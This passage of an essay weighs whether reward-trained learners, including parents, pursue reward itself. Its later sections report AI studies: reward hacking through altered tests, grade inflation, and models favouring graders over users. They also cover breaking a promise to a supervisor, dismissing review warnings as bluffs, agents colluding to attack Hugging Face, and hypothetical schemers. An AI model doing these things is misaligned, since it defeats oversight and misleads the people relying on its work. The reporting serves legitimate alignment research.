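If most people would accept the pleasure of eating pizza in place of the pizza itself, it isn't obvious why a parent should refuse pleasure in place of their child's wellbeing. Reward strengthened both desires, and nothing in the update rule distinguishes between them.

One difference could be what people think about just before the reward. Someone choosing from a menu compares how the dishes will taste, so thoughts of enjoyment are active then and are reinforced. A mother with a crying baby is more likely to wonder whether it is hungry or has a fever. If this explains the difference, care should depend on how it began. If an uncle sees his niece only on outings he expects to enjoy, while her father also sits up with her through ear infections, the uncle should end up caring more about his own enjoyment than the father does. Nobody seems to have tested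 this, and fathers differ from uncles in many other ways.

Another difference is that a child has a life the parent can care about. The child goes on having good and bad days at school when the parent isn't there, and the parent's model of the world includes those days, so the parent's desires can be about how they go. A desire for pizza can hardly be about the pizza in this way, because little remains of it after the meal except how it tasted and how full you feel.

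Turner's exception for hunger suggests a third possibility. A starving person takes the pizza without the pleasure because they need food and know that pleasure won't feed them. A parent likewise knows that their own pleasure won't feed the child. But the starving person has an innate drive that responds to lack of food. For the comparison to hold, parents would need innate drives that respond to how the child is doing, and Turner's essay doesn't describe any.

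## The dispute over whether the argument needs model-free learning, 2022 to 2024

Turner's 2023 note limits the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free methods, but one of the essay's main examples is people, who plan. Either the human example can't support the essay, or the essay's lesson also holds for learners that plan. Turner thinks it holds for many of them. Other researchers disputed this in comment threads from 2022 to 2024. The dispute matters for the example of parents because a parent who had only habits could do very little for a child.

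### Whether people are good evidence

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised two objections soon after the essay appeared. He expected an agent that understands the world well to get more reward by aiming for reward directly than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour reward-seeking. He also thought humans were weak evidence for Turner's argument, because human brains do a lot besides learning from reward. He doubted that reward learning alone could explain why parents want their children to succeed or why people fear death.

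The objection about people is serious for the argument about parents. Suppose genes and upbringing supply half of a mother's love for her son and reward supplies the rest. She may refuse the pill because of the half that reward didn't build. Her refusal would then be weak evidence about what reward does to a learner's goals. Juechems and Summerfield also see open problems in using reward learning as a model of animals, such as explaining how the same thing's value can change with context.

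Turner answered that he had never claimed people learn only from reward, and that a simple learning process can produce complicated behaviour. Byrnes compared the brain to a computer program for a model-based learner. He would call the whole program a reinforcement learner, even though it includes code for building the world model, setting up the network and moving data around. He accepted that some brain circuits are not learned from reward. For instance, genes specify the circuit that regulates the heartbeat, since nobody would survive learning it by trial and error.

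Byrnes said that he would have written the essay about a class of model-based learners that includes people, and softened its claim from "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". That claim is much weaker. Turner's version suggests that most parents would refuse the pill, whereas Byrnes's is compatible with half of them taking it. Still, the weaker claim is enough to answer anyone who concludes, as Slote tentatively did, that a desire must be selfish because reward produced it.

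### Small gaps between reward and the task

Turner had argued that real learners never try everything, so they may never discover wireheading. Christiano replied that such an agent could come to want the task instead of reward only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Byrnes disagreed. If the task and the reward are closely correlated in an agent's early experience, it may come to want the task, the reward or both, and he thought it hard to predict which. An agent that ends up wanting the task, and is clever enough, can then avoid situations where the two diverge, just as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs.

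Another commenter found this plausible if reward and task diverge only in rare, dramatic cases, such as an AI seizing control of its reward, but less plausible if they diverge in small ways everywhere. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like.

A father can avoid heroin and the pill, which are rare and dramatic, but he can't avoid a toddler who smiles more at biscuits than at carrots. His reward and her welfare therefore differ slightly at almost every meal. Byrnes answered that a learning algorithm may favour one goal even when another brings slightly more reward. That is true, but it doesn't establish which goal a parent's brain would favour.

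### An agent that foresees its own training

Turner gave Christiano an example of an agent that would avoid a large reward. The agent has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now wants raspberries. A new maze contains a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can foresee that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries and then collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze.

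One reader called this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward of 100 would change it can also predict the reward itself, and any sensible planner would seek that reward. The reader bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its games and plans with it, would go for the blueberry.

A defender of Turner answered that predicting a reward and wanting it are separate. The agent's model may predict a reward of 100 for the blueberry and 1 for the raspberry, while its value function, which has learned only from raspberries, scores them at 0 and 1. The agent takes the blueberry if it chooses by predicted reward and the raspberry if it chooses by its value function. But EfficientZero also trains its value function on its own plans. Once its model predicts the 100, the blueberry's score should rise to match, and the program would want the blueberry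 before it had ever had one.

Parents resemble EfficientZero here if merely knowing that something would be rewarding can make a person want it, which is a factual question about brains. Byrnes thinks this effect is weak. He has never taken cocaine and is mostly indifferent to the idea, though he is sure it would give him intense feelings. People get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. This is only an anecdote, and people do try drugs that their friends recommend. But it seems unlikely that a mother would start to crave the pill after reading an accurate leaflet about it.

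The kind of learning also affects how an agent can protect its values. A commenter pointed out an argument that the agent should do the opposite and collect blueberries to keep its taste for raspberries. Byrnes replied that this makes sense if training keeps or discards whole policies after each attempt, as evolution does with animals, because an agent that earns little reward would disappear along with its goals. It makes no sense if reward edits desires one at a time, because each blueberry would strengthen the taste for blueberries. Reward edits parents' desires during their lives, so a father who wants to go on loving his daughter has a reason to avoid a drug that would compete with her.

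### Planners that search for reward

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, thought Turner's essay covered a narrow class of learners and misled readers about the rest. His main counterexample was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero looks ahead from each position along many lines of play. A neural network estimates the chance of winning from the positions these lines reach, and the program averages the estimates to score each move. If a line reaches the end of the game, the program uses the actual result under the rules.

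Suppose AlphaZero's network overvalues captures. It estimates a 90% chance of winning after one capture and 60% after a quiet move. The program then searches further and finds nine positions after the capture that are nearly lost, at 10% each. The average for the capture falls to (90 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 18%, so AlphaZero plays the quiet move. Gwern argued that with enough search, the network's mistakes stop affecting the choice of move, and only the reward for winning matters. He also noted that Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a large one.

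Turner replied that AlphaZero wasn't optimizing for reward, because most of its strength comes from the network, which may have learned to favour things that correlated with reward in the past. He would accept Gwern's description if most of the optimization came from searching directly on reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for the highest expected reward across all computable worlds, meets that condition. In his essay, Turner accepts that AIXI would end up wireheading but doubts that real learners come to resemble it.

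AlphaZero's network plays extremely well without any search, but Turner's criterion concerns where a system's skill comes from, which can differ from what the system is aiming for. A strong chess player can find good moves at a glance and still use the thinking time to try to win. Similarly, a father might do most of his caring by habit, and the small part he plans could still determine whether he takes the pill.

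Gwern's example is also weaker than it looks, because AlphaZero's search can't include a plan that gets the reward without the win. Its reward is the result of the game, and its model contains only the game. Turner defines a reward optimizer by how it treats such plans, so AlphaZero doesn't test his claim. It judges the positions it predicts by a fixed rule about who has won, much like the utility agents that Everitt and Hutter contrasted with reward maximizers. A parent who judged predicted futures by a fixed rule about the child's welfare would refuse the pill.

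AlphaZero also has an advantage over parents because it can calculate the reward for any finished game, so more search brings its scores closer to the true reward. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has to predict rewards from the ones it has already received. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes assumes that people are like MuZero in this respect. If so, a mother's estimates may be wrong about anything she hasn't lived through, however long she thinks.

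The salt-starved rats may be a partial exception, since they went for the lever before tasting salt in their new state. One commenter thought the rats could do this because they could evaluate the reward of situations they had never been in. If parents can do this too, their choice may depend on what they imagine. The thought of a suffering child might trigger one innate drive and the thought of a beaming face another, and the pill involves both.

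### The two-armed bandit

Gwern also argued that model-free training can produce a network that plans. His example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. In the simplest version, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. A network with no inputs learns by REINFORCE to pull the left arm. The programmer then stops the training and swaps the arms. The network keeps pulling left because it has learned an action and cannot detect that the action no longer earns a reward.

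Resuming training helps only slowly. If the network pulls left 99% of the time, it tries the right arm about once in 100 pulls. Until it tries the right arm, it learns nothing, because REINFORCE multiplies each update by the reward, which is 0 for the left arm.

The programmer could instead use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and feed it the history of its rewards, keeping the same training rule. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then abruptly switches, even though its weights are frozen. During training, it learned that the arms sometimes swap and how many failures to allow before switching.

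Five failures could be the right number. Suppose the better arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 50, or 0.02. Each failure multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, because a failure is that many times as likely if the arms have swapped.

| Failures in a row | Odds that the arms have swapped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
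| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.38 |

After the fifth failure a swap is more likely than not, so an agent seeking reward should change arms. Gwern thinks the trained network does something equivalent to this calculation. If so, a training rule that contains no model of the world has produced a network that uses one to get reward.

The example shows that you can't infer what a trained network does from its training rule alone. But it can't show how the network would answer the pill question, because in a bandit the reward is the whole task. The switching also doesn't prove that the network plans. Gwern notes that a one-line rule could do the same: repeat the last choice if recent rewards add up to enough, and otherwise switch.

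A father whose baby no longer settles to the usual song may likewise try another after a few bad nights, without weeks of relearning. He is treating the crying as evidence about the baby, as anyone who cared about her sleep would. The bandit is more worrying in that the recurrent network received reward as an input and so could respond to it, while Turner's robot did not receive it. Parents notice their own good feelings, so they have the information they would need to start choosing actions by how good they feel.

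### Herd's view that people pursue reward badly

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher whose work in neuroscience focused on dopamine, argued in October 2024 that people do optimize for reward, but badly. He began with facts that seem to support Turner's view. People make sacrifices that get them killed, and they usually say they would refuse the experience machine. They seem to pursue the things that have brought them reward, such as protecting the people they love, rather than reward itself. Herd couldn't attribute this to habit, because people plan when a decision is important.

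Herd explains this by saying that people estimate future reward crudely, imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how good or bad each one seems. A father considering the experience machine might picture a blissful day, worth +10, and his daughter crying because he has gone, worth −30. The average is −10, so he refuses. A full count would include 40 years of blissful days, worth 146,000 in total at +10 each, and his distress would end once he was inside and no longer knew that he had left her. If Herd is right, the father has misjudged the reward, and a better reasoner would plug in.

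Herd admits that his view rests on theory and that he knows of no neuroscience that tests it directly. His closest thing to evidence is that some rich hedonists with a lot of free time say they love new experiences in general rather than any particular activity. Self-sacrifice is harder for him to explain. Someone who jumps into a river to save a child may misjudge the danger in the rush, but a woman who delays her own cancer treatment until her baby is born has weeks to think about it. If better reasoning brought people closer to maximizing reward, such choices should get rarer as people had more time to think. Her case isn't conclusive, though, because she might expect unbearable guilt if she chose otherwise.

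Another commenter disputed Herd's prediction that more rational people pursue reward more strictly. The commenter argued that any such tendency must be weak, because some very capable people give up reward when it conflicts with what they value most, and that a weak tendency would prove little. Even if more intelligent people preferred classical music to K-pop, a clever K-pop fan wouldn't be making a mistake. The commenter also suspected that some hedonists don't realize that other intelligent people care about more than their own pleasure.

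Herd and Byrnes agree on much of the mechanism, including that a learned reaction to imagined outcomes makes the father refuse. They disagree about what should happen when someone shows him the full count and he accepts it as correct. If his reaction was an estimate of his own future reward, he should now revise it, as he would revise his estimate of a journey time. If it was a desire about his daughter, the count gives him no reason to change his mind. Byrnes expects the reaction to stay the same, because he thinks people can know their gut reaction misjudges future reward and still act on it.

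A reaction that persists after correction could also be an error, like the fear of flying in someone who knows the statistics. But most nervous flyers would be glad to lose their fear, while few fathers would want to stop caring whether their daughters suffer.

### Care made only of habits

If a mother were purely model-free, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, she might rock, feed and soothe a baby very well.

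She would be hopeless at anything whose benefit she had never experienced. A vaccination makes the baby scream today, and preventing a disease gives the mother no reward to learn from. She couldn't sensibly choose a guardian for her children, because the choice matters only after her death.

Saving for her child's education would be even harder to learn. In the simplest form of the temporal-difference update, value moves back only one step each time the learner goes through a sequence of events. If each day is a step and the reward comes 18 years after the birth, it would take 6,570 childhoods for any of its value to reach the day of birth. More sophisticated model-free rules are faster, and she could also copy other parents. But copying doesn't help much if her son has a rare allergy that no other family in the town has dealt with.

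Caring for a child's future therefore requires planning. If Turner's conclusion held only for learners without a model, it would leave out much of what parents do, and he couldn't use parents as evidence for it. But a planner has to score the futures it predicts, and in Byrnes's account the scores come from a value function that reward has edited. A commenter in the blueberry exchange made a similar point about software, arguing that efficient planners rely on learned value functions, which blurs the line between model-based and model-free learning. Parents seem to need both kinds of learning, because past reward shapes what they value and they use a model of the world to work out how to get it.

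A mother who plans will take the pill or refuse it depending on what she scores, as the three scoring rules showed. Better predictions would only make her more certain of her choice.

### What each side would have to show

Gwern and Herd would have to show that people score plans by predicted reward. The clearest sign would be if accurate information about a reward changed parents' choices before they had experienced any of that reward, and changed them more in parents who reason better. Showing that parents like feeling good wouldn't be enough, because Turner and Byrnes already accept that most people have a weak desire for reward.

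Turner and Byrnes would have to show that parents' scores follow the child's welfare even where reward has followed something else, such as smiles. The fact that parents turn down heroin doesn't show this, because the difficult cases are the small daily gaps between reward and welfare. Turner and Byrnes would also have to show that reward helped to build this way of scoring. Otherwise, Christiano could still attribute it to something else in the brain.

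Herd wasn't sure how anyone would test the question. A version of the devaluation experiment might help. Suppose some parents sing their child the same song every bedtime. Experimenters tell half of them that the song no longer helps the child sleep, though they will enjoy singing it as much as ever. They tell the others that the song still works, but that a harmless medicine will stop them getting any pleasure that evening from singing or from seeing the child asleep.

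| How the parent chooses | Told that the song no longer helps | Told that there will be no pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| By habit | Sings | Sings |
| By planning for their own reward | Sings | Stops |
| By planning for the child's sleep | Stops | Sings |

The experimenters would have to measure singing on the first evening, before new experience changed any stored values. They would also have to make singing take some effort, since otherwise a parent who values both the pleasure and the child's sleep would sing in either case and seem to do it out of habit. The hardest part would be getting parents to believe the news about the medicine. A parent who is sure that seeing a sleeping child will always be pleasant would keep singing, and the experimenters could mistake this for concern about the child's sleep.

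## Evidence from AI models trained with reward, 2022 to 2026

It is easier to find out in AI models than in people whether an agent trained with reward comes to pursue the reward, the task, or something that accompanied both. Researchers decide what earns a model reward, and they can even change what it believes about its reward, whereas it would be hard to convince parents that seeing their child asleep will bring them no pleasure.

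### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and lava, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. The agents often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They seemed to have learned to move right rather than to reach the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent is still competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

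During training, the coin, the end of the level and the reward always came together, much like the goal and the red object in Turner's example. The agent then pursued something that had only accompanied the reward, and lost the reward by doing so. This is good evidence that learners can acquire correlates of reward as goals. But the agent saw only the game and had no concept of reward to pursue instead, so we can infer little from this result about agents that have one.

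Agents that misgeneralize still collect many coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A parent could similarly do a child a lot of good while pursuing another goal, as long as the same actions usually served both the goal and the child.

Variety in training helped. Langosco and colleagues' agents made fewer mistakes when the coin was placed randomly in some training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over just the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. This is encouraging for parents, since a child's smiles often don't match the child's welfare, but variety doesn't help when the parent can't tell that the two differ.

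### Reward hacking

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it with reward, often from an automated grader such as a program that tests the model's code. Models sometimes find unintended ways to score well, called reward hacking. For example, a model might write the tests' expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem.

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether reward hacking had proved him wrong. He replied that the term covers two behaviors. One is finding a solution nobody intended, such as copying in the expected answers. The other is trying to raise the reward number itself, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it, which is what a model that wanted reward for its own sake would do. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking researchers have observed is the first kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*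 similarly classifies rote habits such as copying in answers as reward hacking, but not as the pursuit of reward.

Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards changing its own reward function. By his count, Claude changed it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also notes that when a model writes "to get higher reward", the phrase may just mean "to do well", or may repeat text about AI from its training data.

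He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. Disproving this would require a model that chooses reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

Several commenters disagreed with him. One suggested that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wants to solve the task, but that its idea of "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant. Another saw little practical difference between the two kinds of hacking, because a model in ordinary use usually has no reward signal to tamper with. A blunter reply was that reward hacking exists because models optimize reward. This assumes its conclusion, since copying in the answers earns reward whatever the model wants.

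Turner's distinction is sound, but it is not enough for the argument about parents. A father who has learned to want a quiet baby might refuse to press a button that triggers reward in his brain, but still give her sugar water every night to quiet her, because his goal is neither reward nor her welfare.

A model can also learn to collect reward directly if developers give it control over that reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A grade of 1 earns the most reward however good the answer is, and the models inflated their grades. This setup is close to a working version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but training would strengthen high grades even in a model that had never thought about reward.

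### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to do the task behaves the same as one whose goal is a good grade whenever the grader rewards the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, whereas a reward optimizer in Turner's sense does not need to represent its grader.

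They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

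gap = (share using the style when only the grader wants it) − (share using it when only the users want it)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's taste over the users'. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero. The conflict with users is needed because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might treat it as evidence of users' taste and adopt the style to please them.

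To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then tested models from four stages of a training run from o3's development, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

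Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other version, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
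|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so testing them only under that condition would have led people to trust the wrong model.

This is the best evidence so far that training with reward can make an agent pursue whatever it believes will earn reward. It also resembles the evidence Gwern and Herd would need to find in parents, because information about reward changed the models' choices before they had received any reward for the new behaviour. It doesn't settle Turner's prediction, since the experiment didn't test whether the models would interfere with the reward signal.

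The same method suggests that reward hacking and reward-seeking are connected. Redwood Research had trained versions of two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that learned to cheat by altering the tests on their code. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter tests. Hacking now looks like a warning sign of reward-seeking, though Turner is right that it doesn't prove a model seeks reward.

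Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. The late o3 model also differed from the one OpenAI released, which had been through safety training.

### What models write about being graded

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined models' written reasoning during the same o3 training run. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common as training went on, even in one set of tasks where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training included no such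 tests.

Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this period, so models can think more about reward without cheating more. Models can also cheat when reward isn't on their minds.

Safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. Between the end of this run and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about grading in the first test or only stopped writing about it.

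*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which the instructions ask for one kind of number but a hint in the prompt suggests that another kind will score. The late model followed the hint more often than either the early model or the released o3. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that people would review its reasoning, after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

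One reader took this as a sign that the model wanted only reward on the current task. The test's author thought nobody could tell, because a model might also seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining that would change its other goals. Philosophers face the same difficulty in determining what parents ultimately desire, and a model's written reasoning has proved no more decisive than a parent's testimony.

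### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at why the agents did this.

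METR, which evaluates AI systems, had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score them, and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or attempts for about 30%. METR didn't check the classifications in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate.

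The agents put days of work into fooling a grader that they believed would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. This fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that models act on what they believe about the grader.

However, some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that wanted only its own reward shouldn't do this. Some of them reasoned that they had probably failed already and so had little to lose, but METR also found many agents sharing discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and noticed no free-riding. The agents may have wanted the group to beat the test, or may have been generally inclined to help one another. We would also expect an agent that wants to pass to be interested in how the score works,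 whether or not it cares about reward as such.

### Why the same training fits several motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why behaviour in training reveals so little about motives. On their account, a motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. An AI that wants reward will score well, and so will a "schemer", which has a different long-term goal and seeks reward so that developers will keep and use it. An AI with many narrow motives can also score well, for example if it wants to pass tests when there are tests and to please when there is a person.

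Which of these develops depends partly on what the model was like before it was trained with reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a prior belief on evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of a model that wants to do the task as intended, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.5. The intended motive is still more likely after five rounds, by about 2.6 to 1, but after eight rounds reward-seeking is slightly more likely. The amount of training matters as well as its direction, which fits the difference between the early and late o3 models.

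A patchwork of separate motives works badly in new situations, so varied training should favour a general motive such as reward-seeking. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one motive for each may be enough. A patchwork might also be enough for a parent, because a brain may have only a limited number of innate drives.

Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest that a schemer could turn into a plain reward-seeker. If it does nothing in training except get reward, its other goals may fade from disuse. Mill explained the miser the same way. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. This omission would matter even more if the model were applied to parents, who sometimes think hard about what they owe their children.

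A model's motives may also depend on whether its work appears to be graded. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes formed by past reward. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has stylistic habits that probably once earned reward from a grader. It can explain why a user dislikes them and still keep using them, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, changed their plans whenever something failed.

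According to nostalgebraist, flexible pursuit appears mainly in work that looks like a test. In one of its test setups, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model. But nostalgebraist uses the model almost daily to design and write software and hardly ever sees it cheat. This is one person's experience, and a researcher who worked on the metagaming study objected that models regularly hack rewards in everyday coding. Researchers could settle the disagreement by giving models the same tasks with and without signs of grading.

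### From language models to parents

Even if language models pursue reward, parents might not. As Turner conceded, a language model already has ideas about reward when its training with reward begins. People, by contrast, love their friends and families years before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

A grader is also an outside judge whose standards a model can find out. A model that works for its grader may be more like a pupil working for marks than a parent seeking pleasure. None of these experiments shows that a model enjoys a high score.

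Even if language models reliably pursued the task rather than the reward, that would be weak evidence about parents. Human writing is full of people who care about their work and their children, and Claude may have left its reward function alone because of what it learned from that writing rather than from reward.

Language models and parents also learn differently. Developers often reward a model for a whole attempt at a task, and they usually stop training it before people use it. A parent's brain learns from prediction errors throughout the day and keeps learning for life. It may also have innate drives that respond to a baby's laugh or cry, while the graders in these experiments mostly checked code.

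## Steven Byrnes's account of sympathy as a reward, 2024 to 2026

A mother's brain can't check her son's feelings the way an automated grader can check a language model's code by running it. For his happiness to produce a reward signal in her, some inborn mechanism has to detect that he is happy. So far, the argument about parents rests on the assumption that such a mechanism exists. Steven Byrnes proposed one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and has since worked out what it would imply for everyday life and for AI systems that learn as brains do.

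### How a friend's happiness could produce reward

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that genes specify. The learning part includes the cortex and holds everything a person knows. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives. As Turner argued, genes can't refer directly to a learned concept such as "my daughter", yet the thought that she is unhappy at school has to set off the right drive. Byrnes calls this a "symbol grounding problem" in the revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

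Suppose a father is thinking about his daughter, who came home from school in tears. Byrnes's proposal then goes roughly like this.

1. Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face, a way of walking or a voice. Any of them can switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of a person".
2. A learned predictor picks up which thoughts usually accompany that signal and can then switch it on without the detectors. The signal now comes on when the father merely thinks about his daughter.
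3. Other predictors learn about the father's own feelings. His idea of misery usually accompanies real misery in his own body, and one predictor learns this connection.
4. While the person signal is on, his brain briefly ignores the state of his own body. If misery is on his mind during that fraction of a second, it is misery he associates with his daughter. The predictor that learned from his feelings now gives an estimate of hers.
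5. An inborn circuit turns the estimate into reward. If his brain treats her as a friend, her pleasure produces positive reward and her misery negative reward. For an enemy, the signs are reversed.

The size of the reward also depends on how important the other person seems. As a simplified formula:

reward = (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × (importance of the person) × (how good the person seems to feel)

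With invented numbers, a miserable daughter might produce 1 × 5 × (−2) = −10, and an equally miserable colleague 1 × 1 × (−2) = −2. A miserable rival might produce −1 × 2 × (−2) = +4, which is spite.

Byrnes is very confident about the first two steps, partly because nearly all animals have inborn ways of behaving towards their own species. The third and fourth are newer ideas that he feels fairly good about, and he calls the final circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the person signal might be. He suggests that experimenters look for it by locating the brain's face detector, tracing its outputs and testing each destination.

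Existing animal experiments don't settle the matter. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits the last step. But Byrnes acknowledges that rats might just find the sound of a happy squeak rewarding.

*Social drives 1* uses the name "Sympathy Reward" for the reward a person gets when a friend seems to be feeling good and the negative reward when a friend seems to be suffering. This is empathic reward, and the paper proposes a cause for it. The inborn part of the brain can respond to pleasure, pain and arousal, but not to concepts such as schools or vaccines. Sympathy Reward can therefore track how a child seems to feel, but not whether she is getting a good education. A parent's concern for her education has to come from learning or from some other drive.

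### Millidge's view that empathy needs no special drive

Beren Millidge (2023) argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy doesn't require a specially evolved mechanism. Nobody can experience the reward of every possible situation, so the brain learns to estimate it, and its estimates carry over between similar situations. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" share the concept of pain, and keeping separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice as much storage and twice as much experience. Someone who has learned that their own pain is bad should therefore find hers bad too.

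If Millidge's theory is right, a father's sympathy for his daughter starts as a mistake about his own reward. The theory predicts that people will feel the most sympathy for those who resemble them, and that nearly all mammals will show some empathy. In support, Millidge cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so also gave another rat a painful shock.

Byrnes objected in the comments that the brain should correct the mistake. If eating chocolate were the only reward, a child who saw someone else eating it would expect some reward, but none would arrive. If the expectation starts at 0.5 and each disappointment removes a tenth of it, it falls to about 0.06 after 20 occasions. By adulthood, the sight should no longer create any expectation of reward. Byrnes has made the same point with food. People who like tofu can dislike feta because they learn to tell the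 two apart even though they look alike, and it is easier still to tell yourself apart from a friend.

Adults feel for other people, so either something blocks the correction or sympathy brings a reward of its own. Millidge replied that people often lose empathy as they get older and see more suffering. Millidge suggested that where empathy survives, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supply real reward. Millidge thereby accepts much of Byrnes's position, since a system that rewards people for a friend's happiness is a special drive. The two still disagree about how much empathy would exist without such a drive.

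### When the reward stops

The same process of correction applies to any desire. *Social drives 1* says that the brain keeps learning throughout life, so a desire persists only while it reflects a lasting pattern in the reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of someone with depression, who may find that activities they used to enjoy have become unpleasant and then lose the desire to do them.

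Byrnes doesn't apply this to parents, but depression could make a mother lose interest in her son, as the imagined brain fault did. If his laughter stopped producing reward, her desire to make him laugh would gradually fade, even if she had never wanted the reward for its own sake.

However, Sympathy Reward has a positive half and a negative half, and depression might not affect them equally. A depressed mother who feels nothing when her son laughs may still feel dreadful when he is hurt. She would then keep learning from the negative half that his suffering is bad, and would care for him without enjoying it. Researchers could measure whether depressed parents lose concern for a child's distress as readily as they lose delight in the child's company.

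Distance should be less of a threat to care. In Byrnes's example, believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant in itself, because learned predictors can set off the innate reaction. If only the sight of a spider produced negative reward, people would learn that shutting their eyes solves the problem. The negative reward from the belief is real, so the brain has no mistake to correct. Similarly, a father's beliefs about a daughter who has moved abroad can sustain his care for her.

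### The case of Omega and the aliens

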